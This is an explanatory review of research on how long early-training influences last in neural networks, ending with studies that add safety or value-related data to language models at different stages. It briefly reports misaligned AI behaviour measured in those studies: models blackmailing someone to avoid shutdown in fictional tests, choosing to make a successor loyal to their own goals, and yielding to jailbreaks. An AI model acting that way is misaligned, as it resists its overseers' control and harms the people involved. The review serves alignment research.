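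These experiments support Chan's sixth thesis, that early training has a large influence on the outcome. They are harder to reconcile with the seventh, that developers can reliably steer the outcome through their choice of rewards. If a change of 10⁻⁷ can send a network to a different valley, the early phase is sensitive to things that no developer controls. But none of the three experiments varied what the early data taught, so a deliberate early lesson might still have a consistent effect despite this randomness.

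Some evidence also suggests that early changes in a network depend little on the task. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* found that training on blurred photographs, or on a task without labels, could roughly reproduce the changes that ordinary training makes in its first phase, although labels made them happen much faster. If so, early training mostly adapts a network to the structure that photographs share. It would then strongly influence the network's features but have less influence on how the network uses them.

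### How long a network remembers its starting weights

A network's random starting weights are the earliest influence on it. Das and colleagues found that, under a low learning rate, their networks' final accuracy depended on the scale of those weights. With batches of 128, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam or one of two related optimisers cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst starting scales from 26.5 percentage points to between 4.0 and 4.7.

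The number of epochs turned out to be a poor guide to how much a network had forgotten. Das and colleagues propose three other measures, in which η is the learning rate at each step, b is the batch size and λ is now the strength of weight decay:

| What erases the influence | Measure of how far it has gone |
|---|---|
| Randomness of small batches | (1/b) Σ η² |
| Weight decay | λ Σ η |
| Adam and similar optimisers | Σ η |

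Each sum covers every training step. At the low learning rate, the first measure was only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, which would explain why the extra training barely helped. With a learning rate ten times as high and batches of 16, the measure reached 4.7 in 300 epochs, and the gap shrank to 9.7 points.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows why weight decay has this effect. If its output is abx and the learning rate is tiny, then without weight decay a² and b² change by equal amounts, so a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training. Weight decay multiplies this difference by e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of the learning rates. About 15% of the difference remains when λt is 0.94, and less than 0.01% when it is 4.7. In Das and colleagues' image networks, the gap between starting scales was still 17.4 points when λt was 0.94 but below one point when it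 was 4.7.

The formulas come from very simple models, and Das and colleagues tested them on only one family of image networks. But the formulas may help explain the warm-starting results. Ash and Adams's main experiments used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, close to the settings at which Das and colleagues' networks forgot least. Ash and Adams's warm-started networks caught up only under settings that would speed up forgetting.

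Developers who want an early influence to last would face a trade-off with accuracy, because the settings that erased the influence of the starting weights also gave the best accuracy. However, nothing in the training data depended on the scale of those weights. An early disposition that continued to be rewarded would have gradients to maintain it, and these measures do not show how long it would last.

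### Equal scores and different behaviour

These image experiments compare networks mainly by accuracy or weights. For values, it matters more whether two equally accurate networks have learned to rely on different things.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how large this difference can be in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer. On new examples like those in training, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same answer about 93% of the time.

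The researchers then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these examples, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

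In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), fine-tuned language models fell into separate valleys that matched their strategies. On McCoy and colleagues' task, models in one valley largely ignored word order in unfamiliar kinds of sentence, while those in another used rules of thumb about syntax. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting McCoy and colleagues' 100 models by behaviour gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by valley.

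This is closer to what shard theory describes than any difference in accuracy is. Ignoring word order is a disposition, and the models with it scored almost exactly the same in training as those without it. But all 100 models had the same pretraining, and random details of a short second stage determined which shortcut they used, so the result is not evidence that the earliest stage of training matters most.

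Measured differences between runs can also come from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that it would be only 0.21 with an unlimited supply of test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs. This is the opposite of what one would expect if random details mattered less in larger networks. The paper attributes the larger model's variation to unstable fine-tuning, so it may not reflect a choice between strategies.

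More training may reduce reliance on such shortcuts. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measured reliance on shared words as a model's accuracy on examples where the shortcut works minus its accuracy on examples where it fails. Larger models and models trained for longer relied on shared words less. Some of the variation among McCoy and colleagues' models, which trained for only three epochs, might therefore disappear with more training.

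### A misleading cue that survives fine-tuning

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks to use a shortcut. They added a small box to some CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the class of the object. The box was much easier to recognise than a ship or a cat, so the networks learned to rely on it. The researchers then tried to remove this reliance by fine-tuning the networks on 2,500 photographs without boxes.

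The table shows results for networks that had seen the box in 60% of their original training photographs. The last column shows how often the network named the class that the box indicated when the researchers kept the box but replaced the photograph with one of a different object. A network that ignored the box would name that class about 10% of the time.

| Method | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Different object, same box |
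|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on photographs without a box, so a developer who tested it only on those would have found nothing wrong. When a box was present, the network still usually followed it, as it had before fine-tuning.

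This is a clear case of retention, but the conditions favoured it. The fine-tuning data contained no boxes, so fine-tuning never penalised the habit. The networks had also seen many photographs without boxes in their original training, so they already had most of the skill that fine-tuning required. The conditions were similar for Brown and Young's agents, which kept their preference for an early goal that never appeared in the second stage.

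Fine-tuning did remove the habit when every photograph in the original training had a box. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a network has learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it has to change a great deal to classify photographs without boxes. An early disposition may therefore last longer if it is learned alongside skills that are useful later, because later training can then succeed without changing it. Turner's diamond-seeking agent would have many such skills, including playing chess and solving mazes.

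A large learning rate, which helped networks recover from early blur, also removed the habit, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it probably damages useful features too. Their own method, in the last row of the table, builds on the straight-line test. They conjecture that if a barrier separates two networks, even after allowing for swapped units, the networks must rely on different cues. They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and found supporting evidence in larger ones. Their method changes the weights until a barrier separates the network from the original, and also trains it to respond the same way to photographs with and without boxes.

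The method worked very well on these photographs and less well on a harder set with 100 classes. It also requires photographs with and without the cue (here, the box), so a developer has to know roughly what the bad habit is before collecting them.

### Switching languages

Learning a second language is a stricter test of retention because it involves far more change than adapting to photographs without a box. People who move abroad as adults rarely forget their first language entirely, but children can. One study of Korean-born adoptees in France found that they no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea until they were eight.

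In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of small language model, each with more than 100 million parameters, on 600 million tokens of one language and then 600 million of another. They repeated each set of text six times. English came first in some runs, followed by German or Finnish, and second in others.

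Models that switched completely to the second language quickly forgot almost everything about the first. Repeating each language 48 times instead of six made the first stage longer but did not prevent this forgetting. Models that kept seeing the first language while they learned the second forgot nothing.

Starting late did not harm the second language either. Models that learned English second did as well as, or slightly better than, those that alternated between the two languages from the start, whereas people usually do better with early exposure. The models therefore showed neither a loss of plasticity nor the entrenchment that Ellis and Lambon Ralph found in much smaller networks. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that modern models may have enough spare capacity to avoid entrenchment.

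To imitate the human pattern, they had to make the weights harder to change. A method called elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss during the second stage, usually of the form

λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the first stage and Fᵢ is its Fisher information, the measure that Achille and colleagues used to find which connections a network relies on. A weight that mattered a lot for the first language becomes expensive to move. With a strong penalty, the models kept their first language but learned little of the second. Preserving the first language completely increased the loss on the second so much that the model gave the correct continuation about 4.5 times less probability on average. Further training on the second language did not make up the difference.

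These results suggest that values learned early in training might also be lost later. The models had plenty of practice in their first language, but they kept it only if the training data continued to include it or the researchers deliberately protected it. A language is a skill and not a value, and a disposition that used fewer of the model's weights might be easier to preserve. Still, the result agrees with Dong's experiments, in which small models soon lost a skill once it disappeared from their training data.

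### A lost language that was easier to relearn

Results from one of the English tests suggest that some of the first language might survive the switch. Scores fell less when the test allowed the model to retrain on English examples before answering. This alone is weak evidence, because any capable model would benefit from such retraining. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested the idea properly with speech in *Lost but not erased*.

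They trained models of about 109 million parameters to transcribe recordings in English, French or German. To imitate an adopted child's experience, they trained a model to a basic level in one language and then only on another. In the main example, they switched a model from German to French. Within 4,000 training steps, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text fell to 25.9%. A model given scrambled audio scored 25.4%, so the switched model was getting almost no information from the German audio. Its French eventually became as good as that of a model trained only on French.

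Plantinga and colleagues then trained the model on German again. It reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the model that had learned only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than one that had started with English before switching to French, so learning a related language first could not explain the advantage of early German.

The surviving traces were mainly in the first four of the twelve layers that process sound. The researchers played 500 German recordings to each model, then compared the models by which recordings produced similar responses inside them. In those early layers, the responses of the model that started with German stayed somewhat closer to those of a German-only model than expected from French-only training. The resemblance stopped fading after about 15,000 steps of French training. Models that started with English showed a similar pattern, so part of the trace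 reflects features that English and German share.

Plantinga and colleagues tested whether the early layers mattered for relearning by swapping groups of layers between the model with early German and a French-only model. Swapping the first four layers reduced the advantage the most. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance alone because it connects the traces to an effect on learning.

A falling learning rate cannot explain why the traces lasted, because the researchers removed the usual decline from their training schedule and the models learned their first language while the rate was still rising towards its maximum. The loss of German may have been less complete than the test made it look. The researchers measured it by connecting the changing sound-processing layers to the part of the original German model that produces the text. The score was barely above the one for scrambled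 audio, which shows that this older part could no longer make much use of the layers' output. That output could still have contained some information about German, and the relearning results suggest that it did.

The experiments used three fairly similar European languages and one type of model. Plantinga and colleagues expect grammar to leave weaker traces than sounds, because changing the network's lowest layers would disrupt everything built on top of them. The blur experiments fit this explanation of where early learning lasts, but it remains a hypothesis.

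### Telling a trace from a disposition

The speech model and the network that followed boxes both kept something from early training, but only the box-following network kept a disposition, since it named the class that the box indicated without any further training. The speech model's early training on German had no visible effect on its German transcriptions until it began to train on German again.

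To look for a surviving disposition, a researcher should test the network in the old situation before any retraining. To look for a trace, the researcher should retrain it on the old behaviour and check whether it learns faster than a network that never learned that behaviour. Early training can also speed up learning in general, so the comparison should include a network with a different early history, like the speech models that began with English.

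Suppose an AI system learns early to flatter its users and later training removes the habit. If the system stops flattering people even in unusual conversations, the early disposition no longer controls what it does. But if it needs 860 examples to start flattering again where another system would need 1,000, it has kept a trace of the habit. Careless retraining could then bring the flattery back a little sooner, though this would not show that the system secretly still wanted to flatter anyone. Developers could likewise restore a good habit a little sooner if a trace of it remained.

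The box habit and the first language lasted for different lengths of time, probably more because of conflict with the new training than because of age. Learning to predict French or English text lowers the probability of continuing in German, so it steadily works against the old behaviour. Training on photographs without boxes did not push the image network to change its response to boxes. A fairer test of early values needs such a conflict, as in the proposed experiment with robots that learn to prefer red and are then rewarded for choosing blue.

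## Language models given value-related data at different times

Language models allow a direct test of early values because developers can add text about good behaviour at any stage of training. Pretraining comes first and often uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Some developers end it with midtraining, a shorter stage with better data. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies. Preference optimisation often follows and makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that people prefer.

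Developers have mostly waited until post-training to teach models values. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) were among the first to teach human preferences during pretraining. Their models, which had about 100 million parameters, wrote less toxic text than models that learned the preferences through fine-tuning. More recent experiments use larger models and vary the timing more finely.

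### Safety data from the start or later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. To make safety data from harmful web pages, they rewrote some pages to explain the danger while keeping the facts, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also inserted a tag at random points in harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the tag wherever text becomes dangerous.

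One model received the safety data from the start. Two others trained only on safe text at first, and received the safety data after 20% of pretraining in one case and 60% in the other. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout, so its training data included neither the harmful material nor the lessons about it.

Sam and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. They tested the models after pretraining, after fine-tuning on conversations that included refusals, and after further training on school mathematics problems. Such mathematics training often weakens refusals, even though it is unrelated to safety.

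The best starting point depended on the decoding method, which is the rule for turning a model's probabilities into text. In top-k sampling, an ordinary method, the program picks each token at random from the k most likely (ten in this case), favouring the likelier ones. The other method, SafeBeam, uses the tags. It develops ten drafts of a reply in parallel and discards the half to which the model gives the highest probability of being followed by a tag.

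With top-k sampling, the safest models after pretraining were the ones that started on the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through, and the least safe was the one that saw only safe text. Delayed starts also did best after fine-tuning on conversations, and a start at about 20% did best after fine-tuning on mathematics. With SafeBeam, the earliest start did best at all three points. However, delayed starts were much more robust on a harder test, in which an attacking program searched for strings of characters that would make the fine-tuned model comply.

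These results do not fit a simple rule that earlier is better. With top-k sampling, the model that missed the safety data for the first 360 billion tokens was safer after pretraining than the model that had the data from the start. We can treat the missing data as a deficit, like the blur in the image experiments. If safety had a critical period at the start of pretraining, this deficit should have made the model less safe.

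Sam and colleagues suggest that models learn safety lessons better once they grasp language, and that very early lessons may teach only shallow rules. SafeBeam requires the model to predict the tag accurately, and long practice may matter more for that. A simple classifier reading the final layer's activity also separated safe from harmful text best in the model given safety data earliest. Early data therefore seems to have helped the model recognise harm, which is different from being disposed to avoid it.

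An earlier start also meant more safety data, because every model that received the data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. The extra data could explain the advantage with SafeBeam, but not the results with top-k sampling, where the model with the most safety data was not the safest. Since no model stopped receiving safety data during pretraining, the experiment doesn't show how long the effects of early data would last without repetition.

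### A small amount of favourable text near the end

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model behaves like the AI systems described in its training data, which is a broader disposition than refusing harmful requests. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. They also generated millions of synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in another.

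Their test has 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues generated no documents for the other 1,503, so these show whether the effect generalises. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training:

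| Training data | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

In the last two rows, the added documents made up about 1% of the data throughout pretraining and midtraining, or 5.5 billion tokens. To test the effect of timing, Tice and colleagues also trained models that received only 500 million tokens of these documents, either during midtraining or afterwards, in a final billion tokens of training that was half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data.

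Before post-training, documents introduced later changed the model's choices more, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout made the misaligned choice 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them only at the very end.

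Using about ten times as much data, most of it early in training, therefore produced a gain of two percentage points. This gain may be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind. They repeated the test with eight versions of the prompt, which measures sensitivity to wording but not variation between runs.

The latest documents had the largest effect before post-training but not after it, as one would expect if some of their influence came from being recent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about compassion, likewise notes that material learned last may be more salient, but adds that mixing the documents in throughout pretraining might work better.

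The results for documents about badly behaved AI are harder to reconcile with durable early values. A model trained on these documents throughout pretraining was less misaligned after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only late, some models remained more misaligned after post-training. If values learned early were especially durable, the early documents should have done more lasting harm. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

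Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again at the start of midtraining, which also made the late documents somewhat more effective. Pawlak had found that a similar learning-rate reset nearly removed the damage to image networks from early training on blurred images. Late data may match the effect of early data only if the updates are large enough.

The favourable effect survived ordinary post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But post-training did not oppose what the models had learned from the documents. Its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power.

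### Reflections from the start of pretraining

The best evidence for introducing value-related data early comes from Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. In about 10% of the documents, they inserted a short reflection in the voice of an assistant that follows a written constitution. After a passage on how to cheat pensioners, for instance, the assistant might say that it would never help with this because honesty matters and people would get hurt. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and totaled about 2.7 billion tokens in the larger runs.

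One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and a third in both ways. All three then trained on 300,000 conversations in the same assistant's voice.

Minder and colleagues made sure that the late model learned from exactly the same reflections and ordinary text as the early one. They showed the late model the chosen documents a second time in the final stage, but calculated the loss only on the reflections.

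The early model followed the constitution better than the late one and made safer choices in moral dilemmas that its training had never targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and hiding them so that patients can keep the drug. The early model chose the risky option less often than the late one, by 19 percentage points among the larger models and about 4 points among the smaller ones. On the hardest questions about the constitution, the early model's lead grew from about 7 points to 14.

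Minder and colleagues also used the dilemmas to rank 16 values by how strongly each model favoured them. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model and the models that had never seen a reflection ranked learning and creativity highest. A tendency to favour truthfulness across many unfamiliar dilemmas is close to what this report means by a value, although these models only chose between written options.

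The late model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) as well as the early one, or slightly better. Minder and colleagues think recent reflections may strengthen refusals. This may partly explain why Sam and colleagues saw no general advantage for an early start, since their safety tests also measured compliance with harmful requests. Minder and colleagues cite the study by Sam and colleagues as showing that earlier safety data makes models more robust, but its results support this only for some tests.

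Learning rate might explain why Minder and colleagues' results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found that late data worked almost as well as early data. The difference between refusals and broader values does not explain the conflict, because Tice and colleagues tested broad dispositions. They raised the learning rate before adding their midtraining documents, whereas Minder and colleagues added the late reflections during the cooldown, when a model's learning rate normally falls towards zero. The late model may therefore have changed little because its updates were small. Minder and colleagues did not report testing the late reflections with a higher learning rate.

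The method of equalising the data may also have disadvantaged the late model. In an experiment on the smaller models, Minder and colleagues trained one model on reflections from the start but computed no loss on the harmful documents around them. That model followed the constitution hardly better than one without reflections. The late model also learned its reflections with no loss on the surrounding text, though it had learned that text earlier. If reflections work best when a model learns them together with their documents, the late model lacked that benefit as well as an early start.

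The "early" model's training data also included reflections until the end of pretraining. Its advantage may have come from the reflections being spread over many contexts and a long period, rather than from their presence in the first few billion tokens. Training a model with reflections only in the first half of pretraining would help to separate these explanations.

### How well the reflections lasted

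Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, and the early models still did better on the constitution and the dilemmas. In another test, they removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model without reflections never cited the missing article, but the early model still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, so it must have learned about the article in pretraining.

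But the safer choices in the dilemmas depended on post-training that matched the assistant in the reflections. When Minder and colleagues used the same prompts with ordinary replies, most of the early model's extra advantage disappeared. An early disposition may therefore exist in the weights but have little effect until later training connects it to the assistant. In shard theory, this would be a shard that is rarely active.

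Finally, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model became worse at following the constitution and avoiding risky choices, though the models given reflections early still did better than the others. The models' refusals of harmful requests weakened much more. On one test, the share of successful jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data brought the share back to about 2% and largely restored the models' values too.

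The early models kept their lead when later training had nothing to do with values, but nothing in the chemistry rewarded the opposite choice.

### Early exposure to music and chemistry

To support early exposure, Minder and colleagues cite two studies of when to introduce specialised knowledge. Neither study concerns values, but both control some factors that the value studies leave uncertain.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models, mostly with 135 million parameters, on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They mixed some music data into pretraining for certain models, then trained every model on the music data until its performance stopped improving. By then, all the models predicted music about equally well. After training on a further 200 million tokens of chemistry, the models that had music in their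 pretraining data retained more of their ability to predict music.

The extra music data might explain this result, so Feng and colleagues also ran a version in which every model saw each piece of music data exactly once. Moving more of that data into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry training. The best split was between the two extremes. These results suggest that a developer can't judge how durable a behaviour is from how well the model performs when post-training ends.

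Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network, like those used to study critical periods. Some of its features are useful only for music, and others are useful for several tasks. If pretraining includes a little music, the network starts to develop the music-only features. Later training on chemistry gives these features no gradient, so they survive. Without music in pretraining, the music-only features have a strength of exactly zero, so they get no gradient and cannot grow. The network then has to learn music by changing shared features, which later training on chemistry overwrites.

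This would be a true critical period, since no amount of later music could create the missing features. But that holds only if their starting strength is exactly zero. In the formula of Saxe and colleagues, if a feature's true strength is 1, lowering its starting strength from 0.01 to one millionth only triples the time it takes to become half learned. A real network's weights are rarely all zero along some direction, so a missed early lesson is more likely to cause a delay than a permanent gap.

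Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. They mixed in 300 million tokens of chemistry, music or mathematical proofs, repeated many times, and then fine-tuned the models on the same specialised data. These models had a final loss on new examples 0.8% to 2.0% lower than models that saw the specialised data only in fine-tuning.

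Neither more fine-tuning nor mixing general text into the fine-tuning closed this gap. Baek and colleagues let each model repeat the specialised data for as long as it helped, but after about five passes the models began to memorise the examples and did worse on new ones. In pretraining, the models could see the same data more than 30 times with much less harm, because general text surrounded it.

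In one case, though, late data did better, as long as it was mixed with general text. With only 30 million tokens of music available, the best approach was to pretrain on general text for 180 billion tokens and then make music 1% of the last 20 billion. The model therefore saw 200 million tokens of music, or nearly seven passes through the collection. Using 0.1% music throughout all 200 billion tokens gave the model the same amount of music but worked less well.

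Much of the apparent advantage of early data may therefore come from mixing it with other data. This could also apply to the reflections of Minder and colleagues, because the early model's training spread them out among ordinary text, while the late model's training put them all in a short final stage.

### Which part of post-training sets expressed values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during post-training, without changing when the value-related data arrived. They asked the models 550 questions about 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Another language model judged whether each reply was supportive, neutral or opposed. They use "value drift" to mean any shift in these stances, a looser sense than Turner's.

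Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the average probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of instructions and replies, instead raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15. Both shifts reflected the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

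Preference optimisation with two popular datasets generally changed the stances less. On climate change, however, one method raised the probability of support by 0.27 and another by 0.20, both more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference optimisation as minimal or absent, which is too strong for some topics.

The stances were also less fixed than they looked. In the popular datasets, the preferred and rejected replies usually differed in style rather than opinion, so they provided little signal for changing the model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed reply. With these pairs, a method called DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 when the supportive reply was preferred. When the opposed reply was preferred, the model moved only part of the way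 towards opposition.

The reinforcement learning method PPO still barely moved the stances, but it includes a term designed to hold the model in place. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π, π₀)

where r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, π is the current model, π₀ is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, and D measures how far their probabilities differ. A larger β makes it more costly to depart from the earlier model. When Bhatia and colleagues lowered β, the stances moved more. DPO also measures its changes against the earlier model, which may be why it reinforced existing stances more easily than it reversed them.

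Part of the durability of these stances therefore came from a choice the developers made, not from early learning. Elastic weight consolidation had a similar effect on language models that switched from one language to another.

Something similar may happen in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests covering moral dilemmas, harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks, these models scored much like the finished products, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

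The team warns against applying this result to other model families. The study also attributes these behaviours to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, so it can't show how much each contributed. And the behaviours may have persisted because the later stages put little pressure on the models to change them.

The fine-tuning data may not contain the traits that appear during this stage. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. A developer who knows when a trait appeared may still not know which data produced it.

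### Earlier lessons under later reinforcement

Reinforcement learning is a more demanding test of earlier training, because it can reward behaviour that conflicts with what the model learned. Anthropic has tested whether the effects of training on documents about good behaviour survive reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and on stories about admirable AI characters, after pretraining but before the models learned to chat. In fictional tests where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

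Kutasov and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train several versions of a smaller Claude model, some with this earlier training and some without. The versions trained on the documents stayed ahead throughout. But this stage rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. The result shows that the two kinds of training can add to each other, but not whether the documents' effect would have lasted if the rewards had favoured harmful behaviour.

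They also suggest that earlier models resorted to blackmail because safety training had mostly covered conversations. In unfamiliar situations where the model could act by itself, they argue, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. In one test that supports this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, pretraining keeps its influence mainly in situations that later training doesn't cover, as the first goal did in Brown and Young's agents.

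Earlier documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different written specifications of how a model should behave. After identical fine-tuning, the models could still have different values. This is good evidence that one stage of training affects how a model generalises from the next, but the experimenters changed the content of the earlier stage, not the order of the stages, so it doesn't show that the same documents would have had less effect if they had come later.

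Other attempts to shape values through midtraining have had mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, the effects tended to disappear when the models later learned to reason at length. In another, the effects were weaker when a model had to resist pressure or a conflict after fine-tuning.

### Whether values have a critical period

If values had a critical period, a model that missed value-related data early could not make up for it by training on the same data later. None of these studies shows that. Sam and colleagues found that starting the safety data late could make models safer with ordinary decoding. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of late data had nearly the same effect as a much larger amount spread throughout training.

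Minder and colleagues come closest to showing a critical period, because they matched the reflections given to the early and late models and still found a large gap in broad dispositions. Recency can't explain that gap, since it should have favoured the late model. But the late model saw its reflections while the learning rate was falling, which may explain the gap, and nobody tried giving it more of them. If the late model could catch up when given 5 billion tokens of reflections instead of 2.7 billion, early data would be more efficient but there would be no critical period.

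Testing the effect of timing alone would require a different design. One model could train on the reflections only in the first fifth of pretraining and another only in the last fifth, with the same learning rate and the same mixture of ordinary text around them. Both would then train on a further 100 billion tokens without reflections, so that neither benefited from having seen them recently. The experimenters would repeat this with several random seeds and give extra copies of the late model more reflections and a higher learning rate. If even those copies never matched the early model on unfamiliar dilemmas, but could still learn unrelated material as well as it could, that would be strong evidence of a critical period.

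Shard theory needs a further test, because a value that is hard to install late is not necessarily hard to remove. As in the proposed test with robots that learn to prefer red, experimenters could wait until both models were equally truthful, then reward convincing falsehoods and compare how quickly each model changed. None of the timing studies above makes this comparison.
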